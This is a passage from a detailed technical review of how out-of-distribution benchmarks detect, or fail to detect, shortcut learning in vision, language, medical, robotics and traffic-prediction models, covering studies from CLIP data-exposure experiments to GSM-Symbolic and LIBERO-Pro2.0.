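The evidence that some OOD tests beat the ID test is much weaker. TriviaQA's advantage comes from only two pairs of models out of 45. It also requires counting answer length as a shortcut, although Mikula and colleagues found that most models depend on answer length about as much as people do. Without answer length, the ID test does better than TriviaQA. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are far behind either way.

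Even with good overall agreement, the top-ranked model may not be the one that relies least on shortcuts. A large T5 model ranked first on NewsQA, but it lost an average of 4.65% of its accuracy when shortcuts failed, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model. Most of that difference again comes from answer length.

Štefánik and colleagues attribute part of the problem to shortcuts that the training and test datasets share. They trained the same kind of model on each dataset and used SQuAD's validation questions to measure how much each model relied on the same shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD. If a shortcut also works in the OOD data, relying on it raises the score, as in the cow test with 93% agreement.

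Shared shortcuts can't explain the whole pattern, though. Training on TriviaQA encouraged heavy reliance, yet TriviaQA was the best test for detecting it. NaturalQuestions was the worst test, even though the model trained on it was no more reliant than the SQuAD model. The researchers suggest that unusual formatting may explain this. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections, and those in NaturalQuestions contain references, so these tests may mostly measure how well a model handles the format. The researchers didn't test this explanation by removing the markers.

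Mikula and colleagues had already found that a better OOD score can accompany greater reliance on a shortcut. They trained a model with a method meant to reduce its preference for answers close to question words. The model's average score on three OOD datasets rose by 2.8 points, with a 7.5-point gain on NaturalQuestions, but its prediction bias for that shortcut also rose by 1.1 points. Another method reduced prediction bias the most on average but lowered OOD scores by an average of 5.3 points. A developer looking only at OOD scores would have preferred the first method and might have credited it with removing the shortcut.

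Both studies cover one task and only known shortcuts, so a model may rely on others, as in the Whac-A-Mole experiments. With only ten models, two unrelated rankings would often have a tau as far from zero as 0.25, so the results can't establish whether SearchQA is slightly informative or uninformative. The high values also don't prove that OOD tests detect shortcuts specifically, because larger and better models tend to do well on every test. Still, the study is strong evidence against choosing an OOD dataset merely because it comes from a different source.

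### Using OOD tests during development

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equal ID scores. Stress tests can distinguish such models. The main kinds are comparisons between subgroups, tests on shifted data, and edits to individual inputs. The first corresponds to splitting, the second includes OOD benchmarks, and the third corresponds to editing.

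Underspecification is a good reason to run several stress tests, because a model chosen for its resistance to one shift may be no better than other models under a different shift. It is also a reason to test the exact model that will be used, because a good result for one training run may not hold for another with a different random seed.

When developers use an OOD set to choose between models, it becomes validation data. This leaks test information in the same way as choosing settings on the test domain in DomainBed, but more slowly, since researchers may reuse a public benchmark for years.

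Some of the resulting gain is luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 models that each have a true accuracy of 70% on OOD images and make independent errors. On a test set of 1,000 images, the best model will score about 72.7% on average. With 7,500 images, the size of ImageNet-A, it will score about 71%. Models usually share many errors, which would make the effect smaller. Luck alone is therefore a modest problem for a large benchmark, though it is serious for a group of two images.

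A larger risk is that the gain is real but specific to the benchmark's kind of shift. For example, a developer who tuned on ImageNet-R would have chosen DeepAugment, and a new collection of paintings would probably have confirmed the choice. Only a test with a different kind of shift, such as the French storefronts, would have exposed the problem. Developers should therefore keep at least one such test out of the tuning process and use it once at the end.

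D'Amour and colleagues, quoted in Datanami (2020), suggest building stress tests around the requirements of each application "rather than standardizing on specific benchmarks". For a model that predicts medical risk, this might mean testing it on data from later years, other patient groups or clinics that are run differently. Such tests are harder to compare across laboratories than a public benchmark, but they are more relevant to deciding whether to use the model.

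## When the training data already cover the test

ImageNet-R's images of paintings and toys are out-of-distribution (OOD) for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but probably not for a model trained on billions of pictures from the web, where such images are common. Nobody has looked at most of those training pictures, so a high OOD score could mean either that the model generalizes to unfamiliar images or that its training data included similar ones.

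Hendrycks and colleagues ran into this problem in the supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They compared versions of the large network ResNeXt-101, including one pretrained on a set of Instagram pictures about a thousand times the size of ImageNet.

| ResNeXt-101 | Error on photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.2% | 57.5% | 10.2% | 66.7 |
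| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.1% | 47.9% | 11.5% | 44.5 |
| with Instagram pretraining | 4.1% | 24.2% | 45.4% | 51.7 |

Instagram pretraining more than halved the error on the renditions in ImageNet-R. But renditions are common on Instagram, and Hendrycks and colleagues had no reason to think the pretraining data excluded them. They wrote that without examining the training images, they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this network. The corruption results fit the suspicion that the pretraining data covered the renditions, since the Instagram network beat the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix on only two of the 15 corruptions, fog and brightness, which both vary in ordinary photographs.

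### CLIP and the source of its robustness

The same question applies to CLIP on a larger scale. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web to match each picture to its own caption rather than another picture's. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a lynx" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the test's own training set.

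The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-101. It scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R, 77.2% on ImageNet-A and 72.3% on ObjectNet. Across seven natural shifts, CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet and OOD accuracy by up to 75%. Taori and colleagues had already found that, among accurate models, those with the greatest effective robustness (OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts) had mostly been trained on much more data, though extra data did not always help.

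Radford and colleagues suggested that a zero-shot model, which never trained on ImageNet, can't exploit patterns found only in ImageNet. When they used ImageNet's labels to fit a new classifier to CLIP's features, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 4.7 points and average accuracy over the seven distribution shifts fell slightly. The new classifier may have picked up spurious features, but the researchers said they could not confidently explain the result. They also cautioned that a zero-shot model can still use a spurious correlation that holds in both its training data and the test. For example, web photos of cows often show grass, so a model trained on them could still rely on grass to recognize cows.

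Copies of test images in the training data explain little of CLIP's success. Radford and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of images from 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. They estimated that the overlap raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points. But a model can train on many paintings without seeing the ones in the test. The researchers thought CLIP's large gain on ImageNet-R probably reflected creative content in its training data.

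In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the phrases used at test time, and the training objective of matching images with text. To test the effect of captions separately from that of images, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They then trained CLIP on these pictures with the text, and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with class labels. When OOD accuracy was plotted against ID accuracy, the two kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

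They also tried the reverse, training without a language model on a more varied set of 15 million Flickr pictures. They pretrained a network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it on labels found by searching the captions for class names. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a CLIP model trained on the same pictures with captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness. Changing the test phrases or the training objective made little difference, and earlier work had shown that more data of the same kind moves a model along the line without moving it off the line.

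This leaves the choice of images as the main cause. It doesn't settle whether CLIP learned features from varied photographs that carry over to new styles, or had simply trained on those styles.

### Removing the pictures closest to the test

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested how training on pictures similar to the test images affects CLIP, by removing such pictures and retraining it. They started with about 200 million pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture and removed every web picture that was more similar, so that the remaining web pictures were no closer to the test than ImageNet's were. They measured similarity by comparing the features that a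 CLIP model computes for each picture.

| Web pictures removed | Number | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% | 23.3% | 44.0% |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% | 23.4% | 45.1% |
| Closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% | 22.2% | 44.4% |

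ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. A model trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on it. CLIP scored about 36 points higher, and removing the closest pictures from its training data lowered its score by 5.4 points, or 15% of that advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches contribute to CLIP's performance but can't explain most of it.

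Their method leaves many sketches in the training data, though. It might remove a sketch of a dog that resembles one in the test but keep sketches of cats. The researchers acknowledged this and explained that removing every sketch would have required a near-perfect sketch detector, and that it was unclear whether a tattoo, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph, should count as a sketch.

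### Training without renditions

A year later, some of the same researchers built a detector anyway. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION pictures and 12,000 test images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They counted pictures with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Using classifiers trained on these labels, they found that at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION pictures were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. More than 11 million renditions remained after the earlier pruning.

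The researchers then collected 57 million natural pictures and trained CLIP on them from scratch. For comparison, they also trained it on 57 million random LAION pictures, and on a version of the natural set with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions. They cleaned the test sets because some supposed renditions were natural pictures, including at least one in 20 of the images in ImageNet-R. The table gives average accuracy on five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets after cleaning.

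| Training pictures (57 million each) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions was only 45% as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on random web pictures. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data creates an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalization.

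Some ability remained, since 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. But renditions left in the natural set may explain part of it, because even a few can help. When the detector labeled a picture natural, it was correct 98% of the time on the pictures used to tune it and 95% on a separate sample, so one to three million of the 57 million pictures may not be natural.

The two experiments are compatible because they remove different images from the training data. CLIP loses little performance when the training data include many drawings but not the ones most like the test images, and it loses a lot when they include hardly any drawings. Exposure to a style seems to matter much more than exposure to close matches.

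Exposure to renditions doesn't explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which contain photographs, the model trained only on natural pictures had about as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary web data. Web photographs may include more odd angles and cluttered rooms than ImageNet does, which would be another kind of exposure. This explanation is harder to test because nobody has a clear rule for which photographs to remove.

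An ability learned from exposure can still be useful. Training on drawings of cows without realistic hide may lead a model to rely more on shape and less on texture. Even if it doesn't, someone who needs to classify paintings still benefits. But the model's ImageNet-R score no longer indicates how it would handle a style it has never seen, which is what the benchmark used to measure.

### Several in-distribution tests

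A related problem is that effective robustness depends on which test counts as in-distribution. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on the 15 million Flickr pictures. The Flickr models appeared more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the ID test was held-out Flickr pictures. Each group scored lower on an ID test drawn from the other group's data, which lowered the OOD score expected of it.

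Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two ID tests, one for each training source. If a model scores x on one and y on the other, its expected OOD accuracy β is given by

log-odds of β(x, y) = a × (log-odds of x) + b × (log-odds of y) + c,

where a, b and c come from fitting many models. The models now lie near a plane instead of a line.

They applied this to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION pictures, or on mixtures of the two. The LAION models' effective robustness, averaged over four OOD tests, was 6.0 points with ImageNet as the only ID test and zero with both ID tests. On ImageNet-R, using both ID tests raised the share of variation that the prediction explained from 22% to 98%.

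Adding a second variable always improves the fit somewhat, so models left out of the fitting are a better check. Publicly available CLIP models trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 22.6 points with one ID test and 1.3 points with two, although the two-test figure was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R. This fits the exposure explanation, because if LAION's test pictures include renditions, a model's score on them already reflects some skill with renditions, and the two-test measure doesn't count that skill as effective robustness.

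The method requires knowing what every model was trained on, which rules out many leading models because their training data are private. It also keeps the same OOD test sets, which Shi and colleagues note may no longer be out-of-distribution for models trained on web-scale data.

### Scores near the ceiling

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, April 2025) reported that a model from Meta scored 92.6% on ImageNet-A and 96.5% on ImageNet-R zero-shot. Google's SigLIP 2 scored 90.5% and 96.6%. These are the highest published zero-shot scores in the paper's comparison. ResNet-50 had scored 2.2% and 36.1%, and humans were estimated to score about 90% on ImageNet-A.

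Strong models now score nearly the same on ImageNet-R. In the same comparison, a model with 0.3 billion parameters scored 95.2%, while one with 17.5 billion scored 95.7%. Meta's best model and SigLIP 2 differ by about 30 images out of 30,000. Scores on ImageNet-A still differ a little, but Meta's model gets only about 555 of its images wrong, and volunteers had earlier found 127 images in the set that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

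Factors other than training data also affected these scores. OpenAI's CLIP models all trained on the same 400 million pairs, but a small one scored 31.4% on ImageNet-A and the largest scored 77.2%. Image resolution also seems to matter, as expected for a test with many tiny objects. Bolya and colleagues added a final stage of training at higher resolution while keeping the training images and the amount of computation fixed. ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.5 points, and the average over ImageNet and five OOD tests rose by 1.4. However, they were using these tests to develop their training method, so the tests partly served as validation data.

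A model that scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A avoids most of the errors that ResNet-50 made, but it may still use shortcuts. CLIP's low score on ImageNet-Hard showed that a model can avoid ResNet-50's errors and still make others.

A high score on ImageNet-R is good evidence that a model doesn't need photographic texture to recognise the benchmark's 200 classes, but weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on backgrounds, since a painted cow often stands on painted grass. Testing for reliance on backgrounds requires a dataset that changes them, such as CounterAnimal.

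### Distortions that are rare on the web

One response is to create images that the web is unlikely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer works for web-trained models because blur, noise and compression are all common online. They easily found LAION pictures that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. Their replacement applies six artificial distortions, each at five levels, to 4,368 ImageNet photographs. The task is to sort the pictures into 16 broad classes, such as "dog", "boat" and "chair", so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

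They also tested 19 university students in a darkened room. Each student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table compares the students with EVA-G, the best of the models.

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | EVA-G | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
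| Vertical lines | redraws it in short coloured strokes | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | shifts sections sideways and separates the colours | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | covers it with squares, circles and stars | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | covers it with patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
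| Average | | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%. Li and colleagues see a "paradigm shift" from humans outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming humans. But EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions, and the best human did better on the first three. Each student saw only two distortions, so the "best human" average must combine several people.

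The sticker results show why a high score on LAION-C is not evidence against shortcuts. At the highest level, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, yet some models still classify the picture correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that these models use the background that remains visible. The distortions make the object harder to see without breaking the link between object and background, so a model that uses the background can score higher than one that ignores it. LAION-C may therefore be what Salaudeen and colleagues call misspecified as a test for background shortcuts.

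The evidence that LAION-C is out-of-distribution is reasonable but indirect. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 units from LAION, while ImageNet-C is 40. Models also score lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers set the hardest levels so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. The two benchmarks still rank models similarly. Among 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models were in the same order.

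LAION-C could also stop being a useful out-of-distribution test, as ImageNet-C did. To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be classified, the researchers fine-tuned a large CLIP model on 336,000 other pictures with the same distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. They ask others not to train on the distortions, but a developer who collects pictures from the web may include some without knowing it.

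### Do rare distortions resemble anything in use?

Li and colleagues accept that their distortions are highly artificial and offer them as a proxy for unexpected input. A few have rough counterparts in practice. Leaves or a fence can hide most of an animal, sunlight through blinds can cast bright and dark patches, and a faulty video link can shift parts of a picture. The mosaic has no obvious counterpart. Li and colleagues compare results on LAION-C with results on other benchmarks and with human performance, but not with performance in any practical application, so its value as a proxy is mostly assumed.

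Real images can also be rare on the web. A hospital's microscope slides or a factory's inspection photographs may never appear online, even though a model used there would have to process them. But publishing them as a benchmark would make them available for training.

Natural photographs can still be difficult for the strongest models. Bolya and colleagues' best model scored only 62.3% on Dollar Street's household objects. But Bell and colleagues reported a low K for that dataset, which suggests that the difficulty comes from something other than spurious correlations. Dollar Street may therefore be a poor test for shortcuts, even though it remains hard for web-trained models.

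## Tests for language models and robots

When a model's training data are private, some researchers generate questions that did not exist when the model was trained. Others start from a model's mistakes and look for the cue behind them. When a model writes an answer or moves a robot arm, researchers can also examine the specific error, which can reveal the rule that produced it.

### Sentences made of the same words

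*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test for models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. HANS was designed around a rule that models were suspected of using, that if the first sentence contains all the words of the second, the second follows. The rule gives the right answer for "The actor and the judge slept" and "The judge slept", but the wrong one for "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Adversarial NLI covers the same task but does not start from a suspected rule.

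McCoy and colleagues had reason to suspect this rule because MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs used for training, contains 2,158 pairs that support it and only 261 that contradict it. They wrote templates and filled them with different nouns and verbs to make 30,000 new pairs. The rule gives the wrong answer for half of these. Two narrower versions of the rule have their own templates.

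| Suspected rule | BERT's accuracy where the rule works | BERT's accuracy where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence follows if the first contains all its words | 95% | 16% |
| A sentence follows if it is an unbroken run of words in the first | 99% | 4% |
| A sentence follows if it is a complete clause or phrase of the first | 98% | 16% |

BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. Its six HANS scores average 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the average hides a pattern. A model that guessed would score about 50% both on examples where "follows" is the correct answer and on examples where it is not. A model that answers "follows" whenever the words overlap would score 100% on the first group and zero on the second, and BERT's scores were close to this.

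Three linguists averaged 97%, so the pairs are not simply too hard. Online participants averaged 76%, but they did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), so the suspected rules don't explain their mistakes.

Adding 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to about 100% in every group. When the researchers left some templates out, the results were mixed. BERT got every pair wrong in one omitted group, where the first sentence is passive and the second follows from it. In all the passive pairs still in the training data, the second sentence didn't follow, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one.

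These scores are now history, and HANS matters mainly for its design, which applies the logic of Colored MNIST to language.

### School mathematics with fresh numbers

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, has been public for years, so a model may have been trained on its test questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turns 100 of the GSM8K problems into templates that can generate new ones.

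If someone picks x kiwis on Friday, y on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, the total is always 3x + y. A template for such a problem stores the wording, the formula, a range for each number and any conditions, such as that a division must leave no remainder. Software then draws names and numbers to fill in the template. The researchers made 50 versions of each of 100 problems and tested 25 models on all 5,000 versions.

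GSM-Symbolic also includes harder problems with extra steps, and a set called GSM-NoOp, in which each problem has an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. With the added detail that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, the total is still 190. The models o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

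| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses that matter | One clause that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in questions lowers scores slightly, and researchers disagree about what the drop means. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw it as a hint that test questions had leaked into training data. In 2025, Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that many of the differences were not statistically significant. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points, so the objection is reasonable for most single models. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a model that understands a problem should solve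 it whatever the names are, so even random variation counts against the model. That is a fair complaint about reliability, but it isn't evidence that the questions leaked.

The published table gives Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version exactly the same average and spread on the new problems, although their scores on the original problems differ by 13 points. One result was probably copied into both rows.

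The irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by far more than chance could explain. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause generally did not restore their accuracy, though a few weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models were matching patterns instead of reasoning logically. Alternatively, the models may have learned, correctly, that school problems rarely mention a number the solver doesn't need. People learn this too, and without human scores on GSM-NoOp it is hard to say how unusual the models' mistakes are.

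The published results end with o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The models of 2025 and 2026 are much better at mathematics, so these scores don't show how they would perform, and the broad conclusion about reasoning is now less convincing. Even within the table, accuracy with the irrelevant clause rises from 18% to 77%. The templates remain useful because anyone can generate new problems for a new model. Tests that combine text with images give more recent evidence on what happens when researchers alter a question.

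### Working back from a model's mistakes

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in models that answer questions about pictures. Such a model might answer "rainy" because someone in the picture is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining.

The researchers began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then proposed misleading cues that might explain its mistakes, and 1,717 questions remained after that step. Human reviewers kept 194. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models scored 30 points lower with the cue present. This left 124 questions, each with its own cue.

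| Model | The 124 original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models in the study scored below chance on the original questions. GPT-4o's score means little, because the researchers selected questions that it had got wrong. The other models' scores are better evidence, since a score below chance means that a model chose some wrong answer more often than it would have by guessing.

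It is less clear whether the models rely on the listed cues. With ten pictures in each group, a 30-point difference is only three pictures. A model that was right half the time with or without the cue would show such a difference by chance in about 13% of cases, and at least one of three such models would do so in about a third. Because 64% of the candidates passed, many of the cues are probably real, but some are likely to have passed by chance. Some categories, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, also don't look like shortcuts, because the mistake is about the object itself.

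The table's last two columns don't isolate the cue either, because they compare generated pictures with unrelated ordinary questions, which may just be easier. The matching pictures without the cue would be a better comparison, but Yang and colleagues used those only to select questions.

Warning the models about misleading features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning helped more. After a Qwen model was trained on generated pictures for some of the cues, its accuracy on questions with other cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models depend on shortcuts for part of their normal performance. The Qwen model may also have learned to avoid whichever answer looks most obvious, which would help on every question in this training set but reduce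 accuracy elsewhere.

### Medical questions without the image

A simpler test removes the evidence altogether. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), with and without the accompanying images.

| Questions | GPT-5, with image | GPT-5, without | GPT-4o, with image | GPT-4o, without |
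|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,141 from JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| 743 from NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.9% | 37.3% |
| 175 from NEJM that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

Clinicians judged that the text alone is enough to answer most of the JAMA benchmark's questions, so a high score on it is poor evidence that a model can read a scan.

The last row is more revealing because GPT-5 scored well above the 20% expected from guessing on 175 questions that clinicians had agreed nobody could answer from the text. The text often asks only for the diagnosis. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which would be the better response in a clinic.

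To find the source of the extra 18 points, the researchers replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell as they replaced more of them, reaching 20% when all four were new. If GPT-5 had simply favored common diagnoses, it should still have picked some of them from the new list. The result suggests it used something about the original set of options, either because it had seen that set in training or because the right answer stands out among wrong answers written to resemble it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

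Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They attribute the fall to learned associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read. The result also shows that GPT-5 used the images to some extent. A model that ignored them would repeat its old answers, so after the swap it could be right on at most the 16.7% of questions it had previously got wrong. GPT-5's higher score means that the swap changed its answer on at least a third of the questions.

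### The agent that ran past the coin

Some shortcuts are easy to see in robots and game-playing agents. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a now standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards it for reaching a coin. The agent must run and jump past obstacles, and software generates a new layout for each level.

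During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward, just as shape and position both fitted the training images of stars and moons. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

The agent's route shows that the new levels were not too difficult, because an agent that can reach the end of a level can usually reach a coin on the way. A low success rate alone could not have shown this. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. The route doesn't fully identify the goal, since an agent that heads for the end wall and one that always moves right would take the same route. Moving the coin in even a small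 share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

### Robot arms under 42 kinds of change

Robot benchmarks usually report only how often the robot completes its task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policies control a simulated arm in tabletop tasks from LIBERO, a popular benchmark on which many policies now score above 90%.

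The new benchmark has 22 static shifts, which are in place before the arm starts, and 20 runtime shifts, which occur while it is moving. Examples include a moved object, a blocked path, a displaced camera and a reworded instruction. The researchers ran every changed task, checked the videos in six rounds and removed any tasks that had become impossible.

| Policy | Unchanged tasks | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
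|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

Success rates on unchanged tasks ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% across all 17 policies. Runtime shifts lowered them by an average of 26.5 points. Some rankings also reversed. FastWAM beat π0.5 on unchanged tasks but fell behind it under both runtime and static shifts, dropping from second place to joint tenth under static shifts.

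However, only 14 of the 136 pairs of policies change order under runtime shifts, and only 27 under static shifts. The ordinary LIBERO score predicts fairly well which of two policies will do better under these shifts, although it is a poor predictor of how often a policy will succeed.

The paper opens with three examples that look like shortcuts. Policies made their usual grasp after the target object had disappeared, moved almost identically when meaningless text replaced the instruction, and reached for an object's usual position after it had moved. The paper notes that these examples don't establish memorization as the cause, and its main scores can't show this either because they count only success and failure.

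A policy that relies on a shortcut can appear robust when the instruction is reworded. Rewording barely affected most policies, and π0.5 scored 93.3% with and without the static version of this change. π0.5 may understand paraphrases, but a policy that ignored the instruction and relied on the scene would do equally well, because the task stays the same.

Other failures probably have nothing to do with shortcuts. Pausing the arm after a runtime disturbance raised success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five policies tested, which suggests that many of their failures came from continuing to move through the disturbance. Certain pairs of shifts reduced all five policies' success rates to between 9% and 13%, even though each policy succeeded at least 69% of the time when it faced the same shifts separately. A policy that succeeded on only one of the eight test tasks would score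 12.5%. Since such different policies all scored close to that, the combined shifts may have made the other seven tasks nearly impossible.

### Predicting traffic

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to software that predicts where vehicles will go. It takes about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from existing data, scores them on a chosen property, and holds out one end of the scale for testing. One test holds out the scenes most relevant to safety, and another holds out unusual road layouts.

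A third test comes closer to testing for a shortcut. It deletes the background road users, those that human annotators did not mark as influencing the self-driving car, from the 15% of scenes that have the most of them. Ideally, this should not affect the predictions. For the four main models, the error in the predicted end position was 21% to 27% larger in these scenes than in familiar ones.

Part of that increase must come from the held-out scenes being harder to predict, whether or not other road users are deleted. The study includes a naive model that uses only the car's own past movement, so the deletions can't affect it, yet its error rose by 12%. The harder scenes could account for around half of the main models' increase. Running each scene with and without the background road users would isolate the effect of deleting them.

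Navarro and colleagues combine their results into two scores, using the same formula for both:

score = average over error measures of √[(R₁ / E₁) × (R₂ / E₂)],

where E₁ and E₂ are the model's errors on familiar and held-out scenes, and R₁ and R₂ are reference errors. For "quality", the reference is the naive model. For "stability", it is the same model trained and tested on an ordinary random split. The averages below are calculated from the published results for the three tests.

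| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are almost opposite. The naive model, which can't see the road, is the most stable because it had little accuracy to lose. The same was true of the adversarially trained network on ImageNet-R. Navarro and colleagues report both scores because they recognise this problem.

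### Counting what the robot tried to do

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (October 2026) measured shortcuts in robots more directly in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They trained policies on pairs of tasks in which a visual cue always matched the instruction. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a cube on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right. During training, the background was brown whenever the instruction was "left" and white whenever it was "right".

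A policy could learn to follow either the instruction or the background. To find out which, the researchers crossed them, giving the "left" instruction with a white background and the "right" instruction with a brown one. Besides the success rate, they recorded

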